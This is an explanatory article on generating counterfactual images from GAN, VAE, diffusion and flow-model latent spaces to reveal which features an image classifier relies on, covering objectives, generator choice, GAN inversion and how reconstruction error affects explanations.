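# Counterfactual images from GAN and VAE latent spaces: how to make them and what they show about a classifier

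## The parts of a latent-space counterfactual

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, usually with a probability. The probability does not show which features of the picture led to it. One way to look for those features is to compare the picture with a latent-space counterfactual, a changed version that the classifier puts in a different class. A second neural network, which generates images, produces this version. Researchers have applied the technique to faces, chest X-rays, retinal photographs, animals and plant leaves. They use it to look for bias in a classifier and, in medicine, to check whether a model responds to signs of disease or to incidental features such as the patient's age.

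*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) studies a classifier that predicts whether a face is smiling, using CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with forty labels each. For a face with a closed mouth, classified as "not smiling", the method produces a row of images with the original photograph at the left and generated versions of the same face to its right. The classifier's probability of "smiling" appears above each image. From left to right, the probability rises and the smile grows, while the rest of the face should stay the same. Partway along the row, the probability passes one half and the prediction changes to "smiling".

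The generating network makes each picture from a latent code, a short vector of numbers that represents the face, instead of editing the photograph. A latent traversal is a row of faces, each made by slightly changing this code or an extra input that the network receives with it.

A traversal can also change a feature other than the smile. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton and colleagues moved the codes of CelebA faces in directions that change makeup or apparent age, and measured how much a smile classifier's score changed. If the score changes with the makeup and the generator has not altered the mouth, the classifier may be responding to more than the mouth.

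The change is not always easy to see. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents CelebA counterfactuals made with the generator StyleGAN3. According to the paper, the change is obvious in the first three faces, it takes close inspection to see that the fourth and sixth have stopped smiling, and the fifth still smiles.

The classifier f gives an image x a probability f(x) of belonging to the class of interest, here "smiling". The decision boundary is the set of images at which the prediction switches. With two classes and a threshold of one half, these are the images with f(x) = 0.5. A counterfactual is a version of x changed so that f gives it a different, chosen prediction.

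### Wachter's objective

The usual starting point is a paper on data protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, asked what a company could tell a person about an automated decision without disclosing how its algorithm works. Their example is a refused loan: the applicant earns £30,000, and with £45,000 would have received the loan. The ideal statement of this kind alters as little as possible. They turned the idea into an optimization problem:

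$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed input, y′ the target score, and d a measure of distance. The squared term is zero when the classifier gives x′ exactly the target score. The weight λ sets how heavily a missed target counts relative to a large change. In practice they solve for x′ with one value of λ, raise λ, and solve again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This process changes only the input and leaves the classifier's weights fixed.

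Later papers, such as *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), often replace the squared term with a general classification loss, ℓ(f(x′), y′). The position of λ also varies. In their 2024 survey, *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues attach λ to the term that keeps the image close to the original, so a large λ holds the image in place, whereas in Wachter's formula it pushes the image across the boundary.

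The choice of distance measure strongly affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With ordinary squared distance, the search tended to change the earlier grades, because these span a much narrower range than exam scores. After they rescaled each variable by its spread, most of the change moved to the exam score. The search also proposed impossible values for race, which is coded as 0 or 1 in this dataset, giving 0.3 for one student and −1.0 for another. They corrected this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the solution closer to the original student.

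Images have the same problem, but the easy repair doesn't work for them. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, each of which may take any value in its range, and no rule about single pixels separates a photograph from noise. A search over pixels can therefore spread a tiny change across thousands of them, cross the boundary at a very small total distance, and return a picture that looks identical to the first. A user who asks why the face counts as "not smiling" learns nothing from such a picture. Security researchers call the result an adversarial perturbation, which Wachter and colleagues describe as "a counterfactual by a different name". Their informal explanation is that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that counterfactuals needed further research before they could serve as reliable explanations for photographs.

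The latent-space approach keeps the objective and changes what the search may vary. In place of the pixels, it varies the code z of a generator g:

$$\min_{z} \; d\big(x, g(z)\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(z)), y'\big)$$

Every candidate is now an image that the generator can produce. This is meant to prevent the search from flipping the prediction by adding faint noise to an unchanged image. If the generator produces only faces, the search should have to alter something that varies between faces, such as the mouth. Zaher and colleagues argue that a search in latent space can still end on an adversarial image, because a powerful generator can produce small, meaningless changes that flip the prediction.

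### Generators, codes and encoders

The generators in question come from two families. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE is a pair of networks that train together. The encoder takes an image and returns a small region of latent space, in the standard case a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The training procedure draws a code z from that region, and the other network, the decoder, turns z back into an image. Training maximizes

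$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image x, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to x when it starts from z, and p(z) is a fixed distribution over codes called the prior. The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the prior and subtracts that amount. Without this penalty the encoder could scatter the training images over isolated spots with nothing recognizable between them. With it, the codes gather in one region, and a fresh code from the prior usually decodes to a plausible image.

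The expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of x under the model. Kingma and Welling maximize this bound because the log-probability itself involves an intractable integral over all possible codes. Drawing z at random would block the gradient, so they write z as the mean plus the spread times independent noise, which lets the gradient of the decoder's error reach the encoder and update it.

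Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the other family in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also trains two networks, but against each other. The generator g turns a random code into an image. The discriminator D receives either a training photograph or a generated image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the image is real. The two share one objective with opposite signs:

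$$\min_{g} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(g(z))\big)\big]$$

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the discriminator as an ordinary supervised classifier with the classes "real" and "fake". The discriminator's updates push D(g(z)) toward 0, and the generator's updates push it toward 1. No term in either loss compares a generated image with a particular training image, so the generator only has to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the training set.

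A VAE has an encoder E, which turns a photograph into a code, because training needs that code to compute the reconstruction term. A plain GAN has no encoder, because its training only goes from random codes to images. Explaining a prediction about a real photograph with a GAN therefore requires an added step called inversion, which can be done by training an encoder, searching for a code whose image matches the photograph, or combining the two. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) points to the BiGAN, a variant that learns the inverse mapping together with the generator. With either a VAE or a GAN, the edit starts from the reconstruction g(E(x)), not the photograph x, so any difference between the two is present before the code changes.

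Conditioning adds a second input, c, that the generated image must match. In a conditional GAN the discriminator also receives c, so a realistic image with the wrong c still counts as fake. The condition can be a class name. BigGAN, the generator used in *GANalyze* (Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues, 2019), takes a random code and a label such as "cheeseburger". For counterfactuals, the condition can be the classifier output that the new image should receive. Singla and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins (ten for a step of 0.1) and give the generator the number of the desired bin. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021) gives the generator the original image instead of random noise, along with the classifier's current prediction and the target prediction. VAEs can also take conditions, and *Training Latent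 Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (Yang, 2022) derives the conditional VAE with the same general procedure as the plain one.

Ideally, the code then contains everything about the face that should stay the same, and the condition contains only the score. The architecture alone does not enforce this split, so Singla and colleagues add a loss that penalizes differences between the original image and the image produced by changing its score and then changing it back.

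### The data manifold and the generator's range

Almost none of the images that 49,152 numbers can describe resemble a photograph. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images lie near a region of image space with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. A step along the manifold turns one face into a slightly different face, while a step off it produces an unrealistic image. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional data that lie on a parabola and a classifier whose decision boundary is a straight line. A search over a one-dimensional code moves along the parabola until it reaches the line. An adversarial search leaves the parabola and can cross the line where there are no data.

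Nobody has a formula for the data manifold of faces, so the methods use the generator's range instead, which is the set of all images g(z). For this set to be a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the code, Zaher and colleagues require g to be smooth and its matrix of derivatives to have full rank. They then call the range the data manifold, which is common usage, although the range only approximates that manifold. The designer sets the number of dimensions by choosing the code length, and the shape depends on the training images and on how well training went. The original GAN paper shows that the objective recovers the true data distribution when both networks have enough capacity, but this is a theoretical limit and doesn't guarantee that a particular trained network will do so.

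A generator cannot reproduce some real images. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* reports that some CelebA photographs did not project neatly onto the latent space of StyleGAN3. The generator may also leave out features the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) warns that a GAN trained on retinal photographs will not necessarily draw the signs of a particular disease, and that a GAN that does not draw them cannot explain a classifier for that disease. A search with that GAN would find no counterfactual or would reach the target score by changing some other feature.

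The range also includes unrealistic images, so keeping a counterfactual within it does not guarantee realism. Goetschalckx and colleagues drew codes from the tails of the normal distribution to produce less realistic images, which they used as easy attention checks for people telling real pictures from generated ones. Kirilenko and colleagues note a related hazard for VAEs, where the optimizer can move z outside the region that the prior covers.

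### Three ways to move an image

Given a classifier, a generator and a code, a method can search for a counterfactual separately for each image. xGEM (Joshi and colleagues, 2018) encodes the image and follows the gradient of the objective until the label switches. The result is specific to that image, and the generator can be trained without the classifier. However, every new image requires a new search, and the separate results do not by themselves give a general account of the classifier.

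A method can instead learn one direction for all images. GANalyze, from 2019, keeps the generator fixed and learns a single vector θ such that the image generated from z + αθ scores higher as α grows. Goetschalckx and colleagues wanted to see what makes pictures memorable, so they used a network that predicts memorability in place of a classifier. Once θ is known, each edit takes one addition and one pass through the generator. The approach assumes that moving along θ has a similar effect on the score from any starting point z.

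The remaining option is to train a generator that takes the desired classifier score as input. Singla and colleagues presented progressive exaggeration, the method behind the row of smiling faces, at ICLR in 2020. It holds the code E(x) fixed and changes only the desired score, so a user can produce the whole row without any search. Training with the classifier encourages the generator to draw the details that affect the score, but it also means training a new generator for every classifier.

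StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), combines conditional training with a search for directions. Lang and colleagues train the generator and an encoder with the classifier's output as a condition, then search for single coordinates inside the generator that change the prediction. They criticize earlier generative methods, including GANalyze, for changing every relevant attribute at once. For a classifier of cats and dogs, StylEx is meant to show the effect of pupil size separately from that of an open mouth.

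Diffusion models and flow models have since become the usual generators for counterfactuals. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise over many steps, while flow models learn a path between noise and images that can run in both directions. In 2024, Kirilenko and colleagues called diffusion the state of the art. Researchers still use GANs, and the method that Zaher and colleagues published in 2026 works in the latent space of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3.

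## Choosing the generator

The choice of generator comes first because every counterfactual is an image that the generator can produce. VAEs have an encoder and a smooth latent space, but their images are blurred. GANs produce sharp images, though they can leave out whole kinds of object and need a separate encoder. Diffusion models usually score higher on realism than either, but need many network passes for each image.

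### Why VAE images are blurred

The blur follows from the reconstruction term in the VAE's training objective. With the usual decoder, which treats each pixel as a Gaussian with a fixed spread σ, that term is

$$\log p(x|z) = -\frac{\lVert x - g(z)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

so training minimizes the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. Because the Kullback–Leibler term keeps the encoder's regions wide and close together, those of similar images overlap, and one code z can stand for several training images. The output with the smallest expected squared error is then their average, g(z) = E[x | z]. If two faces share a code and the edge of the lip lies one pixel higher in one of them, the decoder does best by drawing a half-tone at that pixel. Hair and skin texture differ in this way at almost every pixel, so they average out. A classifier that relies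 on fine texture may lose its evidence in the reconstruction, before any edit.

The same overlap makes the latent space easy to search. The decoder has to reproduce an image from any code in that image's region, so a small step in z usually changes the picture only slightly, and few gaps remain between the regions. Putting more weight on the reconstruction term makes the images sharper but the space less regular.

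A smooth latent space does not guarantee a useful gradient. ReLU units output zero for every negative input and pass no gradient back for those inputs. When Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried them in a VAE for handwritten digits in *LeapFactual*, the search left the digits unchanged, so the team kept leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope for negative inputs.

### What a GAN leaves out

GAN training discourages blur because a discriminator can easily distinguish a blurred face from a photograph. The generator does not have to match a particular photograph, so it can draw the lip sharply in any plausible position, but it can also omit things. Its loss depends only on the images it produces, and the discriminator usually evaluates these one at a time, so a street without people looks realistic even if the training set is full of people. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the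 generator produces only a few kinds of image. Kirilenko and colleagues name mode collapse and unstable training as the main difficulties of GANs for counterfactuals.

David Bau, Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured such omissions in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*. They ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with an object class, on training photographs and generated images, and compared the area each class covered. A Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. It mostly left these objects out rather than distorting them, and filled the space with plausible background, so the average image still looked good.

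They then looked for the omissions in single photographs. A poor reconstruction can mean that the search failed to find a suitable code that exists. To reduce this ambiguity, they searched for activations in a middle layer of the generator, which is easier than searching for the initial code. The later layers can make every image that the whole generator can, given the right activations. If those layers cannot reproduce a person standing in front of the church, neither can the whole generator. In their reconstructions, the building remained but people and fences disappeared. A counterfactual made with this GAN therefore could not show that a classifier responds to people, no matter how good the search was.

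The study also found that StyleGAN matched the object statistics of bedroom photographs better than two older GANs did. This comparison is worth repeating for any new generator if a segmentation network exists for the domain. For retinal photographs or X-rays, a specialist may have to check by eye whether the generated images show the relevant signs.

To supply the encoder that a GAN lacks, Zaher and colleagues trained a separate network after the generator, then briefly tuned the two together.

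### StyleGAN's latent spaces

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila, 2019) introduced StyleGAN, which has several latent spaces where a code can be changed. The first is Z, where each code z is 512 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A random draw from Z gives an image like the training images, so a search that stays among probable values of z is less likely to produce unrealistic images. However, few codes in Z closely reproduce a given photograph.

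An eight-layer network maps z to w, another vector of 512 numbers, in a space called W. The normal distribution leaves no gaps in Z, so the mapping from Z to image features has to curve to avoid combinations missing from the training set. Karras and colleagues give long-haired men as an example. W need not follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of this curvature. Single attributes therefore tend to vary along straighter lines in W than in Z, which suits methods that add the same direction to every code.

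StyleGAN normally sends the same w to all its layers. In the extended space W+, each layer receives its own vector. A generator for 1024 × 1024 pixel images has 18 such inputs, so the code grows from 512 to 9,216 numbers. Rameen Abdal, Yipeng Qin and Peter Wonka showed in *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) that, with W+, a generator trained on human faces can reproduce even photographs of cats and cars. Most of these mixed codes never occurred in training, so a close reconstruction in W+ may be harder to edit.

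Inside each layer, a small linear map turns w into style coordinates, each of which scales one feature map. In *StyleSpace Analysis* (2021), Zongze Wu, Dani Lischinski and Eli Shechtman counted 9,088 of these coordinates in a 1024-pixel StyleGAN2. They found that a single coordinate often controls one local feature and affects the rest of the image less than a direction in Z or W does. StylEx searches these coordinates.

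### The generator's training data

A generator learns which features occur and which occur together. If every older person in its training set wears glasses, it is unlikely to learn to generate older faces without them. A search that makes a face look older will then add glasses, whether or not the classifier responds to them. If only most older people in the set wear glasses, the effect is weaker but still present, because codes for older faces with glasses are more common and easier to reach. Narrow data also limit what can be tested, since a generator trained on aligned frontal portraits cannot produce a profile view to test the classifier on.

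Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, encountered the glasses case with an age classifier. Their counterfactuals added glasses to young faces and removed them from old ones. They needed a separate image editor to confirm that glasses shift the classifier's score, since the changes in the counterfactuals might only have reflected the generator's training data.

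The generator and the classifier do not have to be trained on the same dataset. Zaher and colleagues trained attribute classifiers on CelebA and explained them with generators trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs without attribute labels. The two datasets should cover the same kind of image, and the generator's should contain the features being tested in varied combinations. For example, to test whether a skin classifier responds to rulers in the photograph, a user needs a generator trained on images of lesions both with and without rulers.

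### One generator for many classifiers, or one for each

An unconditional generator can be trained without the classifier and reused later with any number of classifiers. It also partly separates errors in the generator from errors in the classifier. If two classifiers give different counterfactuals with the same generator and search, the difference comes from the classifiers. However, the generator may not have learned a small detail that one of the classifiers depends on.

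Conditional training makes such details more likely to appear, but each classifier then needs its own generator, even if it is only a retrained version of an earlier one. Cao and colleagues add that with a poorly chosen architecture, the generator can lose the condition during training. The conditional design also avoids a separate gradient search for each image, in which the classifier's gradient can vanish before the prediction changes.

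The compute needed for training often determines which generator to use. Zaher and colleagues report about 140 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s for each StyleGAN2 that they trained from scratch, one on animal faces and one on plant leaves. If a conditional version takes about as long, training one for each of ten classifiers would take 1,400 GPU-hours. For human faces they used pretrained generators, which avoids this training but means that someone else chose the training data. A VAE for small images takes much less compute to train.

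Searching the latent space also takes time. On 512-pixel animal images, Zaher and colleagues measured 1.6 minutes per image on one H100 for plain gradient descent in latent space, 3.4 minutes for their own method and 5.7 minutes for a method that solves a system of equations at every step. Their method took 7.8 minutes at 1024 pixels. A GAN is therefore fast only when the edit takes a single pass, as with a learned direction or a target score, and it loses much of that advantage when the search takes several hundred steps.

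### Diffusion models

Most comparisons use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A standard recognition network turns two sets of images into feature vectors, and the FID compares the means and covariances of the two sets of vectors. A lower value means the sets are more alike. Values from different datasets or protocols are not comparable.

*Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) includes a table of results for a smile classifier on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution set of 30,000 celebrity faces. DiVE, which uses a VAE, had an FID of 107.0, and STEEX, which uses a GAN, had 21.9. Among the diffusion methods, DiME had 18.1 and the best version of ACE had 3.21. The flip rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the target class, was 97% for DiME and 95% for that version of ACE. The table has no flip rates for DiVE and STEEX. The figures for all methods except the paper's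 own come from earlier papers.

ACE leads partly because it changes very little of each image. Schrodi and colleagues point out that leaving most of an image untouched is enough to get a low FID. A VAE or GAN redraws the whole image, so its FID also includes reconstruction error. The ranking still favours diffusion, but the gap between 107.0 and 3.21 overstates the difference in how realistic the edits themselves are.

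The search method also affects realism. Zaher and colleagues (2026) ran five search methods on the same StyleGAN2 for animal faces and obtained FIDs from 8.3 to 23.5, with flip rates between 92% and 98%. The method with the highest flip rate had an FID of 18.5. They did not test a diffusion method, so their results do not show how StyleGAN2 compares with diffusion.

For broad natural images, diffusion has a clearer advantage. Schrodi and colleagues used a pretrained text-to-image model to explain a classifier of the thousand ImageNet categories, without training a generator on ImageNet. Their counterfactuals had an FID of 21.0 and a flip rate of 84%. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the figures were 14.0 and 83%.

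Both versions use a filter that compares the classifier's gradient, at each denoising step, with the direction in which the diffusion model would move toward the target class. If the two differ by more than a set angle, the filter discards the classifier's gradient. Without the filter, flip rates rose to about 98%, but the FID worsened to 38.0 for the text-to-image version and 21.7 for the other. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress signals from the classifier under study. If the classifier uses a feature that the diffusion model does not associate with the class, that feature may therefore never appear in the images. They also warn that generation is too slow for interactive use, and that general-purpose models may do poorly on biomedical images and carry social biases.

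Diffusion autoencoders now offer a short code too, as VAEs and GANs do. Sobieski and Biecek use one that stores the main content of an image in a vector of typically 512 numbers and the fine details in a full-size noise image. Together, the vector and noise image reconstruct the photograph closely. Sobieski and Biecek keep the noise fixed and move only the vector, along a direction that they find from a single image and the classifier's outputs, without its gradients. On CelebA-HQ, moving along this direction flipped 97.5% of smile predictions, with an FID of 7.26. On five findings in chest X-rays, flip rates ranged from 75% to 91%.

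### LeapFactual: a flow inside the latent space

LeapFactual adds a flow model to a VAE or GAN instead of replacing it. Cao and colleagues take an image's latent code z₁ and the class c that the classifier predicts for it. They draw random noise z₀ of the same length, mark a point z on the line between the two at a random time t from 0 to 1, and train a network v to predict the direction from noise to code:

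$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(t, z, c) - (z_1 - z_0)\big\rVert^2, \qquad z = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

Because v receives the class separately, the noise end of the path does not need to encode the class. To make a counterfactual, the method follows the flow backwards with the current class, which removes class information from the code, and then forwards with the target class. Cao and colleagues call this pair of moves a leap. They take many leaps with small steps, so that the code moves gradually toward the target class and keeps features such as handwriting style. Their proof that the backward move removes exactly the class information assumes an optimal flow, which a trained network only approximates.

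Three methods built on small VAEs were compared on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with measurements such as stroke thickness and slant. Gradient search in latent space reached the target digit in 83% of cases, a conditional VAE in 94% and LeapFactual in 99%. LeapFactual also changed the measured digit area least, by 17% on average against about 25% for the other two. The conditional VAE was given the dataset's digit labels instead of the classifier's outputs, so its result is weak evidence about generators trained on a particular classifier's outputs.

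The method needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients. Cao and colleagues showed this on 1024-pixel faces from StyleGAN3, using the image-and-text model CLIP in place of a human to sort faces into smiling and not smiling. Five leaps changed the label in 71% of cases and twenty leaps in 99%. Training the flow took 80 seconds for the digits and about 22 hours on one A100 processor for the StyleGAN3 codes. They note that longer codes require more computation, which is a reason to combine the method with a compact VAE or GAN.

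An optional second stage pushes the code further into the target class after the prediction has changed. Cao and colleagues tested it on galaxy photographs with a weak classifier, trained on a fifth of the data, and a stronger one trained on all of it. Before this stage, the weak classifier assigned the target class to 98% of the counterfactuals, but the stronger one agreed on only 47%. After 25 extra leaps, agreement rose to 82%, while the images became less similar to the originals. Adding the pushed images to the weak classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding the ordinary counterfactuals lowered it to 79.7%. The pushed images are therefore better examples of the target class, but the ordinary ones are more useful for finding where the weak classifier goes wrong, because they show the changes that were enough to mislead it.

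### When a VAE or GAN is still reasonable

A VAE or GAN is still a sensible choice for a narrow domain with enough training images, such as aligned faces, leaves or single digits. It also suits work that needs thousands of quick edits or a mathematical analysis of the latent space. Zaher and colleagues chose StyleGAN partly because it has one well-defined latent space, whereas a latent diffusion model has several that interact over many random steps. They caution that no search can fully make up for a badly formed latent space. A GAN is a poor choice for photographs of varied scenes because of the omissions that Bau and colleagues found, and a VAE blurs away too much detail.

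| Situation | Reasonable choice | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Small, simple images; little computing power | VAE | Whether the prediction survives the blur |
| Narrow domain, sharp detail, several classifiers | Unconditional StyleGAN | Missing features and the quality of inversion |
| One fixed classifier that depends on subtle details | GAN trained with the classifier's output | The cost of retraining when the classifier changes |
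| Classifier without usable gradients | LeapFactual on a VAE or GAN, or a diffusion autoencoder | Whether features outside the class stay fixed |
| Broad natural images | Pretrained latent diffusion model | Run time, and whether guidance hides the classifier's signal |
| Specialized medical images | Generator trained on that domain | Whether a specialist can see the relevant signs in its images |

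## Encoding a real image and measuring reconstruction error

A real image, such as a patient's X-ray or a photograph of a person's face, doesn't come with a latent code, so a latent-space method must first find one before it can explain a prediction about that image. The image the generator makes from this code usually differs from the original, and the classifier may give it a different score even before any edit. GANalyze avoids this problem by editing only generated images, whose codes are already known.

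### Three ways to invert a GAN

Inversion looks for the code whose image lies closest to the photograph:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \; d\big(x, g(z)\big)$$

Joshi and colleagues define the inverse mapping in xGEM by this minimum. Practical methods only approximate it, and even the exact minimum leaves an error when the photograph lies outside the generator's range.

The most direct method is to optimize the code for each image. The search starts from a random or average code, generates an image, measures how much it differs from the photograph, and follows the gradient to a better code while the generator's weights stay fixed. The usual measure combines the pixel difference with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the two images' features from a pretrained recognition network. According to *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022), the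 search usually takes thousands of steps. It can also stop at a poor code that no small step improves, which *JoIN* (2023) attributes to bad starting points.

An encoder replaces the search with one pass through a network. Training pairs are easy to make because the generator can turn any random code into an image whose code is then known. Photographs have no known code, so training on them can only compare each photograph with its reconstruction. Encoders alone rarely achieve a perfect inversion, and *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* (2025) attributes this to their having to generalize from training images to new ones.

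The third method starts optimization from the encoder's code. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, used it to invert images of faces, cats and cars for StyleGAN2. After the encoder's pass they ran 500 optimization steps, which took 30 to 45 seconds per image on a V100 GPU. The loss penalized distance from the encoder's code to keep the search near it. They also shifted each photograph to centre the object, because GANs tend to generate centred objects. This shift alone can change the classifier's score, so a user who aligns photographs should compute f(x) on the aligned version.

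The extra steps help more on some photographs than on others. *Landscape Learning for Neural Network Inversion* (2022) introduces a learned space in which optimization converges faster. This optimizer became more accurate than a strong encoder after 11 steps on images like the training data, and after only 3 on images from a different domain, which suggests that encoders lose the most accuracy on unusual images.

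### How a VAE encoder differs

A VAE already has an encoder, so it needs no separate inversion step. The encoder returns a mean and a spread, but it is best to use only the mean for an explanation, because a random draw would slightly change the reconstruction and the score on every run.

A VAE's blur is easy to see, but a GAN tends to replace what it cannot reproduce with something equally sharp, such as a different earring or a plain background. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which an algorithm copies every face perfectly but adds a realistic beard to all the men. Each picture would look like a real photograph, and the error would be visible only by comparison with the original. A classifier that responds to beards would give all these men the wrong score before the edit began.

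### Accuracy against editability

A code that reconstructs a photograph more closely can be a worse starting point for editing. Tov and colleagues distinguish distortion, the difference between a photograph and its reconstruction, from editability, how well the image keeps its quality when the code is edited. StyleGAN's extended space W+ uses a separate vector for each layer. This lowers distortion but takes the code into regions where the generator was never trained to produce good images.

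One of their demonstrations uses a generated car whose code in W they know. They inverted the image into the extended space to get a second code that produces nearly the same car, then applied the same edits to both codes. The edits to the original code looked normal, while those to the second code warped the car's shape. Since the starting images were almost identical, the difference must come from where the codes lie.

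For a larger comparison, they trained two encoders for the same fixed generators. The baseline encoder minimized distortion alone. The other, called e4e, produces one vector w and a small offset for each further layer:

$$E(x) = (w,\; w + \Delta_1,\; \ldots,\; w + \Delta_{N-1})$$

A penalty on the size of the offsets keeps the vectors similar. A small discriminator, trained to distinguish the encoder's vectors from the mapping network's, keeps each vector close to W. The spread between a face's vectors averaged 20 with e4e and 325 with the baseline.

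The reconstructions became less exact. LPIPS rose from 0.17 to 0.23 on faces and from 0.36 to 0.45 on horses. It stayed at 0.32 on cars. In one example, the baseline kept a white horse's saddle but deformed its head, while e4e produced a realistic head but lost the saddle. Tov and colleagues showed pairs of edited images to 87 people and asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the e4e version for 86% of the faces, 82% of the cars and 87% of the horses.

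The evidence rests mainly on these human judgements. The baseline's edited faces had the better FID, at 62.5 against 81.1, though Tov and colleagues argue that FID partly measures distortion instead of realism. The participants judged only realism, not whether an edit had changed unrelated features. The result therefore supports a tendency within StyleGAN rather than a general law. Cars were an exception, since e4e improved their edits without a measured increase in distortion.

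Longer optimization can have the same drawback as a larger latent space. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that more optimization steps on a single image make the reconstruction closer but harder to edit, and suggests overfitting as the reason. For a counterfactual, this means choosing between a code that keeps the saddle and one that gives natural-looking edits. Keeping the saddle matters more if the classifier may rely on saddles.

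### Tuning the generator around one image

Pivotal tuning changes the generator instead of looking for a better code. In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) first optimize a code in W, where edits work well, although its image only resembles the photograph. They then hold this code, called the pivot, fixed and adjust the generator's weights until it produces the photograph from that code. The second step minimizes LPIPS plus the squared pixel difference.

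Changing the weights also changes the images generated from other codes. To limit this, each tuning step picks a random code, moves a fixed distance from the pivot toward it, and penalizes differences between the images that the original and tuned generators produce at that point. In a test with one generator tuned to twelve people at once, random faces showed artifacts and shifts of identity without this penalty but stayed almost the same with it.

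Roich and colleagues compared the method with three others on the first 1,000 test photographs of CelebA-HQ. They measured how far each reconstruction was from its photograph. They also applied the same pose edit to every code and measured how far the head turned, since a less editable code gives a smaller turn.

| Inversion method | LPIPS (lower is closer) | Head rotation from the same edit | Time per image |
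|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization in W | 0.40 | 15.0° | About 1 minute |
| Optimization in W+ | 0.34 | 11.2° | 4.5 minutes |
| e4e encoder | 0.40 | 14.6° | Less than 1 second |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 14.9° | Less than 3 minutes |

Pivotal tuning reconstructed the photographs far better than the other methods and kept nearly all the editability of W. It also reproduced face paint and hands in front of the face, which the others lost. The LPIPS values can be compared only within this table, because Tov and colleagues measured 0.23 for the same encoder on faces.

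Besides taking three minutes, the method has two drawbacks for explaining a classifier. Each photograph gets its own generator, so two counterfactuals may differ partly because of their generators, not only because of how the classifier treats the two images. Tuning also trains the generator to draw a detail at one code, but not to vary it. A generator that never produced face paint in training may reproduce it after tuning, yet have no direction in latent space that removes it. The same may happen with a sign of disease. The reconstruction would show the sign and the classifier's score would be right, but no counterfactual could remove it.

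### How reconstruction error enters the explanation

A user who sees a photograph beside its counterfactual will naturally attribute the change in score to the edit. Part of it may come from the reconstruction. With x′ = g(z′) for the counterfactual, the total change splits into two parts:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \underbrace{\big[f(x') - f(g(E(x)))\big]}_{\text{traversal}} + \underbrace{\big[f(g(E(x))) - f(x)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

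Here E stands for whichever inversion method produced the code, including optimization. The equation always holds, because it adds and subtracts the same number.

In an invented example, a smile classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.30, its reconstruction 0.46, and the endpoint of the traversal 0.55. The prediction flips from "not smiling" to "smiling", and the score rises by 0.25 in total. The reconstruction contributed 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16 of that, or 64%, before any edit, and the traversal contributed the other 0.55 − 0.46 = 0.09. If the edit had the same effect on the original photograph, it would raise the score to only 0.39, and the prediction would not flip.

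That last step is an assumption. A classifier is not additive, so an edit that changes the score by 0.09 on the reconstruction may change it by more or less on the photograph. The split shows the stage at which the score changed, but it doesn't measure the edit's effect on the photograph.

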